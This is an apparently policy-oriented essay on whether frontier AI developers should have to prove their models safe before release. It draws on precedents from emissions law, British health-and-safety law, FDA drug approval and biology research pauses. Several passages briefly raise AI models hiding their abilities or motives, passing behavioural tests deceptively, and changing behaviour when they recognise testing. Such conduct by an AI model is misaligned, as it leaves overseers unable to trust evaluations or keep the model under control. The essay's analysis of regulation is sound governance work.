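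The argument from fairness is persuasive for serious risks to outsiders, but it doesn't justify requiring a licence for every chatbot. Sachs shifts the burden only when a threat is "serious", partly because precautions are expensive.

### Developers hold the information

Wasil expected independent auditors to have less money, less expertise and less access to the newest models than the companies they were checking. If the auditors had to prove danger, a company could win simply because the auditors had seen too little. Outside assessors of AI still see little of the kind of non-public information that auditors in older industries rely on.

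Requiring companies to hand over their data and admit inspectors may not be enough if the government still has to prove that a model is unsafe, because a company cannot disclose the results of tests it never ran. Under the US chemicals law of 1976, the government had to prove that a substance posed an unreasonable risk. According to Sachs, manufacturers responded with "strategic ignorance", and 35 years later basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals that had come onto the market. When missing evidence counts against a company, it no longer benefits from leaving its product untested.

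The other difficulty is that developers have both the best information and the strongest reason to slant it. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* warns that developers who choose their own safety auditors create a conflict of interest. It suggests compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital on the assessment. Putting the burden of proof on developers doesn't require anyone to take their word, because they can supply the evidence while someone else chooses the reviewer, as both Wasil's post and the 2024 paper propose.

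Developers may not have the information either, since a model could hide its abilities or motives from them. In that case the argument has to rest on their ability to find out, because they have the weights, the training records and the computers to run experiments.

### The burden gives developers a reason to fund safety research

Placing the burden of proof on developers can give them a financial reason to fund safety research. If a halted model would earn its developer $1 billion a month, spending $300 million on research that ends the halt a month sooner is a good investment. If the company may release the model unless somebody proves it dangerous, the same research brings no such return and might reveal a reason to stop. Sachs calls a burden on firms "an information-forcing device" and cites drug companies' spending on clinical trials. Raman and colleagues hope that developers would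 compete to produce the best safety cases and invent better safety techniques as they do so.

The company, however, wants permission, and making its model safe is only one way to get it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a warning from the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that the high cost of pausing gives developers strong incentives for superficial compliance. A commenter on Wasil's post predicted 6,000-page "proofs" that only firms with large compliance departments could produce, or tests of something narrow, such as whether a model ever uses a racial slur. Another worried that regulators might settle on tests of outward behaviour, which a deceptive model could pass. If regulators then treated any model that passed as safe, companies would have little reason to investigate further.

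Wasil answered that regulators should be flexible about evidence. For example, a developer might argue that its training method prevents deception, which could be easier than detecting it afterwards. Schuett's own remedy is an internal audit function that checks whether the company keeps its commitments. Both would help, but they depend on reviewers who can tell good evidence from bad, and few people can do that for frontier models.

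The incentive to do safety research also weakens as the company's chance of success falls. If the research has a 5 percent chance of ending the halt, the company may do better to spend the money on lobbying or to move abroad. The burden of proof therefore encourages safety research most when the standard is demanding but achievable.

### The two errors have different costs

A regulator can err by allowing an unsafe system or by halting a safe one. Wasil thought the first error was far worse for advanced AI, because an unsafe system could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Halting a safe system would delay its benefits by a few years or decades.

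The costs of these errors determine how sure the regulator should be. Let *H* be the harm if it allows an unsafe system, *D* the loss if it halts a safe one, and *p* the probability that the system is safe. Allowing the system then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*, and halting it has an expected cost of *pD*. The regulator should allow the system only if

(1 − *p*)*H* ≤ *pD*, which means *p* ≥ *H*/(*H* + *D*).

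The fraction on the right is the standard of proof. If *H* and *D* are equal, it is 50 percent, much like the standard in most civil cases. If *H* is 10 times *D*, it is 10/11, or about 91 percent. If *H* is 1,000 times *D*, it is 99.9 percent.

Raising confidence in a model's safety to 99.9 percent takes much better tests than raising it to 91 percent. Suppose experts start out 80 percent confident that a model is safe, and their tests catch 60 percent of dangerous models and never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, their confidence rises to 91 percent, which is just enough when *H* is 10 times *D*. To go from 80 to 99.9 percent, the tests would have to catch 99.6 percent of dangerous models. Passing the weaker tests may therefore be enough evidence of safety when the danger is moderate, but not when it is extreme.

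The loss *D* also depends on how long the halt lasts. Suppose *H* is 1,000 times the loss from a one-month halt. If the missing safeguard will take ten years to build, *D* is 120 times as large as for one month, and the standard falls from 99.9 percent to 89 percent. On this reasoning, a developer benefits from claiming that a safeguard is too hard to build, because a longer halt causes a larger loss. People who think that no benefit can justify certain risks will reject that result. Raman and colleagues take this position on the risks they call intolerable, although they would weigh benefits against lesser risks.

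A more serious complication is that delay may itself risk a catastrophe. The halted system might, for example, have helped to stop a pandemic. Let *q* be the probability that a catastrophe as bad as *H* occurs because a safe system was halted. The loss from halting is then *D* + *qH*, and the standard becomes *H*/(*H* + *D* + *qH*).

| Chance that halting a safe system leads to catastrophe (*q*) | Standard if *H* is 10 times *D* | Standard if *H* is 1,000 times *D* |
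|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 83.3% | 90.8% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 66.6% |

The standard can never exceed 1/(1 + *q*), however large *H* is. A 10 percent chance of catastrophe from delay caps it at about 91 percent, even if an unsafe system would mean extinction. The standard drops a little further if the danger from delay is that a careless rival takes the lead during the halt, because that danger exists whether or not the halted system was safe. The standard is then (1 − *q*)*H*/(*H* + *D*), or 89.9 percent when *q* is 10 percent and *H* is 1,000 times *D*.

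The claim that catastrophe is worse than delay justifies a very high standard only if delay is fairly safe. Two people who agree entirely about a model's dangers can still disagree about halting it because one puts *q* at 1 percent and the other at 50 percent.

The calculation sets how confident we must be that a system is safe, but not who must provide the evidence. Requiring the developer to show with 91 percent confidence that a system is safe allows the same systems as letting the regulator halt any system it can show has more than a 9 percent chance of being unsafe. The case for making the developer provide the evidence rests on fairness, information and incentives.

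### Barnett's objection: why should AI be different?

In a 2023 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a campaigner wrote that the burden of proof should move to "its rightful place", onto AI companies. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, replied that society had almost never asked inventors to prove a technology safe before developing it. Society usually let them go ahead, observed the dangers once many people were using the product, and then imposed controls, as it did with DDT, leaded petrol and asbestos. Food and medicines were exceptions, but the US government had required proof of their safety only since 1938. He concluded that critics had to show why AI was different.

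Barnett feared that the opposite rule would have stifled a great deal of innovation. He also doubted that the public should decide. In almost all of the 20 countries covered by one survey, more people called genetically modified food unsafe than safe, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe. Barnett did expect AI to need heavy regulation eventually, and he favoured targeted rules against harms that people could foresee once they knew the technology better.

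Governments commonly wait to regulate, but his examples of leaded petrol and asbestos can be used to argue against waiting, because both did enormous damage before governments acted. Society also survived those mistakes and could correct them, which it might not be able to do after losing control of an AI system. One commenter added that modern engineers are supposed to identify risks in advance, and that it would be odd to protect innovation by copying the way governments regulated long ago.

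Another commenter proposed a compromise in which critics would have to show that AI could be dangerous in principle, which he thought they had already done, and manufacturers would then have to show that each particular system is safe. Barnett said this made sense, but he thought a general pause required developers to prove that AI is safe in the abstract, whereas an agency that approved new models would ask only about the model in question. A defender of the pause answered that under any real pause, a developer could still prove its own system safe and go ahead. By then the two sides were arguing mainly about how much evidence of danger is enough to shift the burden of proof to developers.

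That evidence has changed since 2023, when Barnett complained that the case for AI risk was mostly abstract and theoretical. The 2026 attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents is concrete evidence of at least one kind of danger. But Barnett also doubted that OpenAI should have to prove GPT-5 safe before releasing it, and the company released that model in 2025 without a catastrophe. That outcome does not show that the risk was acceptable beforehand, but a strict rule would have held back some systems that did no catastrophic harm.

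### When a demand for proof amounts to a ban

Several readers of Wasil's post objected to the word "proof". One of them treated the policy as a ban on AI development. Wasil answered that requiring developers to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt seemed to him quite different from a ban. The reader replied that a ban was the most obvious reading, because nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like. In the reader's view, a duty to prove safety makes sense when people already know which designs are safe and the developer only has to show that it used one. The reader also asked whether any existing AI system could meet the requirement.

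A friendlier reader proposed the term "burden of evidence". He thought that, in practice, developers would report that they had put a certain amount of effort into attacking their own model and had found no problems. This removes the impossible demand for certainty, but it nearly restores the default that Wasil was attacking, in which a model counts as safe because nobody has found a danger. It is an improvement that the company would now pay for the search, but the model would still be presumed safe. Replacing "proof" with "evidence" is satisfactory only if the rule also specifies how strong the evidence must be.

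The standard of *H*/(*H* + *D*) is one way to do that, since it never requires certainty as long as halting a safe system has some downside. It can still amount to a temporary ban if the dangers are extreme and the tests are poor. The argument justifies that ban for a capability that is unacceptable without a safeguard, but there is no good reason to halt a harmless system just because its developer lacks the means to prove it harmless.

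### Sunstein and the precautionary principle

Shifting the burden of proof to developers is a form of the precautionary principle, a family of principles that allow or require action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the harm. The weaker versions hold only that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, applies a weaker version to threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists, officials and activists went further in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of on the public.

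In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted weak versions of the precautionary principle as sensible but attacked strong ones. He argued that a strong principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulating and failing to regulate both create risks. A ban on nuclear power may mean burning more coal. A strict limit on arsenic in drinking water may be so expensive that local suppliers close and their customers dig private wells with even more arsenic in them. Strict testing of medicines keeps some bad drugs off the market but also delays some good ones. A principle that forbids anything that might cause serious harm forbids all of these options, including doing nothing.

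Sunstein thought that people find the principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, assume that nature is benign, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and neglect both probabilities and side effects. He did not dismiss caution about disasters, and observed that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980, even though the gamble costs slightly less on average. But a regulator cannot use that preference to decide what to do when either choice could lead to disaster.

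The objection largely applies to AI too. A halt that prevents an engineered pandemic might also delay the medicine for a natural one. If someone defends a halt by saying that AI might kill everybody and that any such possibility must be ruled out, they also have to address the possibility that the halt itself leads to disaster. The philosopher Neil Manson made the same point in 2002 about what he called the catastrophe principle, which demands precautions against any catastrophe that is merely possible. The principle defeats itself because the precautions might also cause a catastrophe.

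Sachs replies that Sunstein criticizes a version of the approach that is easy to refute. In the version Sachs defends, the threat must be serious and have some scientific support, and the company can overcome the presumption by showing that the risk is acceptable, without having to prove that it is zero. Legislators could also let the company win by proving that the benefits outweigh the dangers, which would require it to address the trade-offs that worry Sunstein. Sachs adds that American law already works this way for new medicines, pesticides and many industrial permits, and has not stopped functioning. He concedes that the approach would work poorly if applied to every risk in life.

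I think the paralysis objection mostly fails if the rule covers only a named danger and counts the risks of delay. Sunstein himself noted that everything depends on what those with the burden must show. But his warning about overlooked risks still matters, because a regulator that is held accountable only for disasters it allowed, and not for benefits it delayed, will tend to set *q* at zero.

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who shares Manson's worry, proposed a narrower principle in 2006. It holds that choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad is reasonable under certain conditions, which he took from John Rawls. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities and care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the alternatives must be ones that could lead to unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic, which excludes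 far-fetched catastrophes.

Advanced AI plausibly meets the condition about probabilities, since expert estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ widely. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because although someone in good health may care little whether a powerful AI system arrives in five years or fifteen, someone with a fatal illness will care a great deal. And if halting has its own realistic and unacceptable worst case, such as a less careful developer taking the lead, Gardiner's principle no longer clearly favours a halt. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that the principle matches our intuitions about the central cases, and doubts that precautionary principles can be ranked from weak to strong.

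*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) instead bases precaution on a general wish to avoid risk, which it argues is a better foundation than a dislike of unknown probabilities. It also shows how to give worst cases extra weight without giving them all of it. As a rough illustration, if *H* is 10 times *D*, doubling the weight of *H* raises the standard from 91 to 95 percent. Someone who reasons this way must also give extra weight to the worst results of delay.

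### Limiting the burden to dangerous capabilities

Dividing the burden is the most practical answer to Barnett, to Sunstein and to the charge that the rule amounts to a ban. Critics or regulators would first have to show that a capability is dangerous, for example that a model with a certain level of biology skill could help a novice make a weapon. A developer would then have to show that its safeguards are adequate, but only if its model has that capability. A company with a translation program would have nothing to prove. Sachs proposes something similar for chemicals, with "precautionary triggers" that single out the most hazardous classes.

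The rule is weakest at the boundary between the two stages, because a developer could avoid the second by not testing whether its model has the dangerous capability. This is another form of strategic ignorance. The rule therefore needs a separate duty to test, with a trigger that applies whether or not the developer has looked for the capability. One candidate is the computing power used in training, which Raman and colleagues describe as the common first measure for identifying models that need closer study, though a poor measure of danger in itself. They also want small increases in a dangerous ability to lead to more testing rather than an immediate halt, so that a company that measures carefully and reports honestly is not worse off than one that does neither.

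## How other industries have handled claims that safety is not feasible

Carmakers, mine owners and drug companies have all told governments that a safety measure was impossible or too expensive, and governments have responded in very different ways. US law gave carmakers one chance to prove that they could not meet a limit. British law excuses an employer who proves that a precaution would cost far too much, while US drug law barely allows this excuse. Biologists have twice suspended research because of doubts about its safety, once voluntarily and once under pressure from the US government.

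### Car exhausts

In the 1960s US law tied the limits on car exhaust to what existing technology could achieve, which gave carmakers little reason to improve it. Judge Leventhal's opinion in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) recounts that the Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers in 1969 for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In December 1970 Congress required new cars, from the 1975 model year, to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. No company knew how to do this, and the law's supporters said openly that they wanted to "force the state of the art". Lawyers call such laws technology-forcing.

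Congress also let carmakers ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the limits for one year. The head of the agency could agree only if he found that the suspension was essential to the public interest or public health, that the company had made every effort in good faith, that the company had established that the technology was not available, and that a study by the National Academy of Sciences did not indicate otherwise. A company that claimed it could not feasibly meet the limits therefore had to prove it.

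Five companies applied, and in May 1972 William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, turned them all down. The test results seemed to weigh against his decision. Of about 500 test cars, only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles over which the law required a car to meet them. Ruckelshaus relied instead on predicted emissions, calculated by multiplying a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a factor for wear.

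The choice of factor could decide whether a car passed. The EPA used 0.8 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age, while the National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. Suppose a car emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, and the limit was 0.41. At 50,000 miles it would emit 0.24 grams per mile by the EPA's factor and pass, but 0.75 by the academy's and fail. General Motors had done little testing of the type of catalytic converter that the EPA favoured, so the agency took the emissions of a General Motors car without a converter and assumed that a converter tested mainly on Fords would work just as well on it.

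The companies went to court, where Leventhal divided the burden of proof according to who had the information. The carmakers had the data on their own cars, so they had to present evidence first, and they submitted their test results. The EPA wanted to override those results with a prediction, so it had to show that its method was reliable. It lost on this point because it had not explained its assumptions or estimated its margin of error.

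Leventhal also refused to hold the companies to a standard of proof close to "beyond a reasonable doubt". They had to show only that the technology was more likely than not to be unavailable. He compared the harm from the two possible errors, much like the comparison of *H* and *D* above. Wrongly granting a suspension would add little pollution, because 1974 cars already emitted 80 percent less hydrocarbons and 69 percent less carbon monoxide than cars without controls. Wrongly refusing one could disrupt an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. The same reasoning would favour the regulator if wrongly granting permission could lead to a catastrophe, so the carmakers' victory gives AI developers little support.

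An EPA official had argued that a wrong refusal would be easier to correct, since the agency could relax the limits later if nobody met them. Leventhal replied that it would probably relax them to the level of the slowest company. Ford seemed to be ahead, and by then would have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars that cost more and drove worse than its rivals'. He also thought it obvious that no government would shut down the car industry. A halt rule for AI could likewise put a developer that pays for the safeguard at a disadvantage to those that wait, if developers expect the regulator to give way.

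Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but thought the court should not have judged the engineering. He admitted that he did not know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations" to say whether the EPA's statistics were sound. He would have required the EPA to let the companies challenge its methods before it decided.

The court sent the case back to the EPA. Time reported that Ruckelshaus then gave the industry an extra year to meet the full limits but set interim standards. These were still strict enough that most new American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year, less than five years after Congress acted. President Ford (1975), in *Statement by the President*, ordered a review of possible health hazards from control devices "first used on 1975 cars", because tests suggested that converters gave off sulphuric acid mist. By then the companies were asking for another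 year's delay, for 1977 models. A *Science* article in the Congressional Record quoted EPA officials who thought the decision might be the agency's toughest yet. The EPA granted the delay, and in 1977 Congress postponed the limits again. Carmakers had to meet the original hydrocarbon limit in 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit, with some exceptions, in 1981.

So the companies were probably right that they could not make the full cut by 1975, but within five years the deadline still produced a device that earlier laws had not. Congress achieved this without halting sales of new cars that fell short of the final limits. That was tolerable because a slightly dirty car does a little harm, and a partial improvement removes some of it. A partly effective safeguard against a bioweapon may not reduce the danger in the same way, because a determined attacker needs to get past it only once.

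### What is "reasonably practicable" at work

British law lets employers argue that a safety measure is too expensive, but they must prove it. In the leading case, part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards. The National Coal Board, which ran the mine, argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, a training presentation by the Barbados Labour Department. The Coal Mines Act of 1911 required the owner to make the roof and sides secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a summary of the 1949 judgment, explains that the owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not "reasonably practicable".

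The Court of Appeal held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it, and was excused only if these were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Coal Board had not shown this, and Edwards's widow won.

Parliament put the same burden on employers in criminal cases. Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In 1975, an MP asked the government to move the burden to the prosecution. The minister refused, saying in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W* (1975) that employers would already have considered what precautions were practicable, since the law required them to.

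Employers have challenged this rule repeatedly. Green and Moody (2021), in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*, describe a case in which a care-home resident died after being scalded in the bath. The company and its director argued that they should only have to offer some evidence for their defence, and that the prosecution should then have to disprove it. In 2021 the Court of Appeal refused to hear the appeal, because the House of Lords had settled the point in 2008. The courts had already conceded that the rule makes "some inroad into the presumption of innocence". The rule applies even when a director could go to prison, but the accused has to meet only the civil standard of proof.

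*ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says that an employer should adopt a safety measure unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable".) This test favours safety, because a measure can be compulsory even when its cost exceeds its benefit. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is plainly too much, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not. There is no fixed formula for cases in between, but HSE mentions rules of thumb under which costs may reach three times the benefits for risks to workers, and two to ten times for risks to the public.

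The *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's views by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, gives the example of a chemical plant explosion that would kill 20 people, seriously injure 40 and slightly injure 200. The checklist values each death at £1.25 million, each serious injury at £140,000 and each slight one at £11,000, so the explosion would do £32.8 million of harm. Its probability is one in 100,000 a year, or one in 4,000 over the plant's 25-year life, so eliminating the risk is worth £32.8 million divided by 4,000, or £8,200. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £82,000.

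The company would therefore have to install a safeguard that cost £60,000, even though that is seven times its estimated benefit. It could probably refuse one that cost £1 million. If the safeguard cost £200,000, the answer would depend on how well the company knew the risk. If explosions might be three times as likely as it estimated, the limit could be £246,000. Under the checklist, a result within such a margin is not a compelling reason to refuse, so uncertainty about the risk weakens an employer's case.

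Under a halt rule, the plant would stay shut if it was unacceptable without the £1 million safeguard, whatever the safeguard cost and even if nobody could build it. Under the British test, by contrast, infeasibility is a good defence, because a precaution that nobody can take is not reasonably practicable. HSE accepts that some accidents will still happen at workplaces that obey the law, because the only way to remove a risk entirely is to stop the activity.

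British law limits this tolerance. According to the checklist, a company cannot use a comparison of costs and benefits to justify an intolerable risk, avoid its other statutory duties, or replace established good practice with something less effective. The law therefore comes close to a halt rule for the worst risks and lets companies weigh costs for the rest.

An AI developer's duty to add a safeguard could depend on which of these categories its system fell into. Suppose a model added a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that killed a million people, which is an average of 1,000 deaths a year. At £1.25 million per death, removing that risk would be worth £1.25 billion a year, and a factor of 10 would raise the limit on what the developer had to spend to £12.5 billion. If the safeguard cost £15 billion a year, the developer could release the model without it, unless the law classed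 the risk as intolerable.

The checklist also limits what counts as a cost. Oil that stays in the ground while engineers work on a platform is not lost, so its owner may count little more than the interest on the delayed income. On the same principle, an AI developer could not count a year's revenue as a cost of a year's halt if it would earn that money later, but it could if rivals permanently took its customers.

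The legal standing of the test is less secure than HSE's guidance suggests. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that *Edwards*, which HSE relies on in a system that criminal courts enforce, was a civil claim for personal injury and came 25 years before the 1974 Act. Criminal courts usually hear a case after somebody has been hurt, so an employer may not find out until then that it has misjudged what is practicable. That is a serious weakness if one mistake could kill a million people.

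### Medicines

American drug companies have had to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug since 1938. But at first, a company could start selling the drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, even if the agency was still undecided. In 1962 Congress required evidence of effectiveness too, gave the FDA control over human trials and in effect abolished automatic approval. Now a company that cannot produce the evidence cannot sell the drug, however difficult or expensive the trials are.

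Congress acted after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, explains that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, had kept the drug off the American market because she thought the company had not tested it adequately. But the company had given out more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets through 1,200 doctors, and ten babies in the United States were born with deformities as a result. The law that controlled sales had put few limits on testing. A halt rule for AI that covered only public release would have a similar gap, since a developer could still give a dangerous model to thousands of testers.

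A drug can cause harm and still count as "safe" to the FDA. An FDA commissioner testified in 1964 that a dictionary definition of safety would have taken insulin off the market, and that the agency had to consider the benefits of lifesaving drugs. An FDA lawyer told Seidman in the 1970s that even thalidomide would be on sale if it cured leukaemia. The FDA approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006, under strict conditions that included pregnancy tests and contraception. The drug was as dangerous as before, but it now had important uses and a safeguard for the people most at risk.

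The 1962 law made new drugs much more expensive to develop. One company's application in 1938 was 27 pages long, and its application for an anaesthetic in 1968 was about 72,000. In 1973, Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, tried to measure the loss. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a compound nobody had sold before. According to his count, as reproduced in lecture notes from Stanford University, companies introduced an average of 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, a drop of about 60 percent.

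Peltzman used data from before the law to estimate how many new drugs companies would have introduced without it, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. According to Seidman, Peltzman estimated that the law cost consumers $300 million to $400 million a year through the loss of new drugs and information, and another $50 million through weaker competition. He estimated that they gained only about $100 million a year from spending less on useless drugs, which left a net loss of $250 million to $350 million a year. He thought the country would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another drug disaster like thalidomide to get major new drugs sooner.

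The FDA replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. But Peltzman had allowed for the earlier trend, and most independent lists of important drugs also showed a fall. His argument was weaker in assuming that only the law had changed. Doctors and drug companies might have become more cautious after thalidomide even without the law, and chemists might already have found the easiest drugs.

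In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas dealt with this problem by comparing the United States with Britain, where doctors and companies had also lived through thalidomide. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, regulation accounts for the remaining factor of two. They estimated more carefully that the 1962 law multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. They had British figures for only two years before 1962, but several of their assumptions tended to understate the effect of regulation. Peltzman was therefore wrong to blame the law for the whole decline, but it did reduce innovation a great deal.

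This evidence is of limited use for judging a duty to prove safety, because Britain introduced its own safety reviews in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The comparison mostly measures the burden of making companies prove that drugs work and of supervising their trials. A halt rule would not make AI developers prove that their models are useful, but it would make them prove that their safeguards work, which could take equally demanding trials.

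Peltzman also probably underestimated the benefits. Demand for new drugs did not fall much in the four years after their introduction, and he inferred from this that few were useless. That assumes doctors soon notice when a drug does nothing. When the FDA reviewed more than 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, it found about 30 percent ineffective. At a Senate hearing in 1973, a senator repeatedly challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans could not get. Peltzman mentioned practolol, a British heart drug, without claiming to be an expert on it. Two years later its manufacturer withdrew it from general use because it had damaged some patients' eyes.

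One example does not settle the matter. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, found better evidence of harmful delay by comparing the drugs available in the two countries from 1962 to 1971. He concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one official distrusted almost everything the companies told him. The agency had reason to be slow. Its commissioner said he could find no congressional hearing about a failure to approve a drug, while hearings about drugs it had approved were too many to count. Wardell's evidence persuaded the FDA to speed up, and he told Congress in 1974 that it had improved markedly.

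In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) found that the faster approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits for both health and the economy. He adds that people waiting for a drug often turn to unproven treatments that the FDA does not regulate. Halting an AI model might similarly lead its users to switch to a less careful developer.

### Two pauses in biological research

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting animal virus genes into bacteria that might infect people. They proposed waiting until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the organisms from spreading. This was close to a halt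 rule, though voluntary, and as far as anyone knows scientists complied.

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and ended the moratorium, which had lasted seven months. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. For some of the work they wanted bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, but no such strain existed yet. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss and his group developed one, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, approved it in 1976. Less risky work had meanwhile resumed. NIH turned the Asilomar agreement into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them from 1978 as experience showed that the early fears had been exaggerated. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, came to regard the whole alarm as a mistake.

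The second pause concerned "gain-of-function" research, here meaning experiments that might make a virus more deadly or contagious. In 2011 two groups had made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, and in 2014 US government laboratories had a series of accidents with anthrax, flu and smallpox. That October the government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 NIH projects at first, but the agency soon exempted ten, five on flu and five on MERS.

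This pause lasted more than three years. The government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, consulted a panel of experts, and lifted the pause in December 2017 when it adopted a new review process. Under this process, a committee examined proposals before the government funded them, asking whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. By early 2019 the committee had approved two flu projects.

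The two pauses ended for different reasons. The scientists at Asilomar allowed riskier experiments to go ahead only with particular precautions, one of which still had to be invented. The gain-of-function pause ended with a new procedure for reviewing proposals, and a laboratory could resume its work without becoming any safer than it had been in 2014. The procedure allowed a committee to reject bad proposals, but it did not settle the dispute. In May 2025, a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had written a new policy.

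Both pauses had advantages that a halt in AI would lack. Few laboratories could do the early recombinant DNA work, most of them relied on public grants, and the first company built on the technique, Genentech, was not founded until 1976. A biologist who waited seven months risked losing a discovery to a competitor but had no product to withdraw and no investors to repay. The gain-of-function pause relied on government funding, which gives officials little power over a privately funded AI developer.

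### How AI differs

Everyone in the *International Harvester* case agreed on what to measure, the grams of pollutant a car emitted per mile, and the EPA had set a procedure for measuring it. They disagreed about how to predict the result. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of whether a model would help an attacker or escape control. Requiring a developer to present its data, as Leventhal did with the carmakers, works less well if nobody knows which data would answer the question.

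Engineers also understood how the older technologies failed. They could use past accidents and the failure rates of individual parts to estimate the probability that a mine roof would collapse or a chemical plant would explode. Nobody can calculate a one in 100,000 chance of an AI catastrophe this way, because there is no record of past ones. The precedents from medicine and biology are more useful, because thalidomide harmed people in a way its makers had not tested for, and the scientists at Asilomar were trying to guard against hazards nobody had observed. But an AI model, unlike a drug, may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

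Most of the older products also had one main use, or a few that a regulator could separate. The FDA approves a drug for stated conditions and can weigh its benefits against its dangers for patients with those conditions. Leventhal could exempt light trucks from the strict limits for cars because trucks were separate vehicles that needed more powerful engines to pull heavy loads. A regulator could rarely separate a general-purpose model's dangerous abilities from its useful ones as easily.

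Finally, AI changes much faster than drugs or cars. A drug is the same molecule ten years after its approval, so the evidence from its trials remains useful. A developer may replace or modify an AI model within months, so a review as long as a drug trial would often end after the version it covered was no longer in use. This is a good reason to make reviews quick and to repeat them after major changes. The speed also makes a halt less disruptive in one respect, because an AI developer that has built a working filter can install it within days, whereas carmakers needed about two years to prepare their factories for a new model.

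## What counts as adequate safety and whether anyone can show it

Regulations define adequate safety in different ways. Carmakers in the 1970s had to meet emissions limits in grams per mile, British employers must take every reasonably practicable precaution, and American drug companies have to persuade the FDA that their drugs are safe and effective. Proposals for AI include a counterpart of each, as well as a standard based on how much a model adds to existing dangers. The choice of standard matters because the same model can pass one and fail another.

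### Four standards

An absolute limit is a maximum probability for a given harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give examples from older industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the yearly risk that a plant kills a given member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Where an industry has two such limits, operators whose risk falls between them usually have to make it as low as reasonably practicable.

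Under other rules, a developer may go ahead if its model's marginal risk is not significant. Marginal risk is what the model adds to existing risk, including the risk from rivals' models. A standard of reasonable measures would instead apply the British test of gross disproportion, which requires the developer to take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

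A company can also require only an argument strong enough to convince a reviewer. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* works roughly this way. It requires the risks to be "sufficiently minimized" before OpenAI releases a model at its "High" threshold. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards needed, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Anthropic has moved to a similar standard.

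Suppose the company with the leaky bioweapon filter wants to offer its model through its own servers. Experts put the chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people at one in 1,000 a year, partly because a rival's model is already on sale. They think the new model would raise that chance by 2 percent, or an extra one in 50,000 a year.

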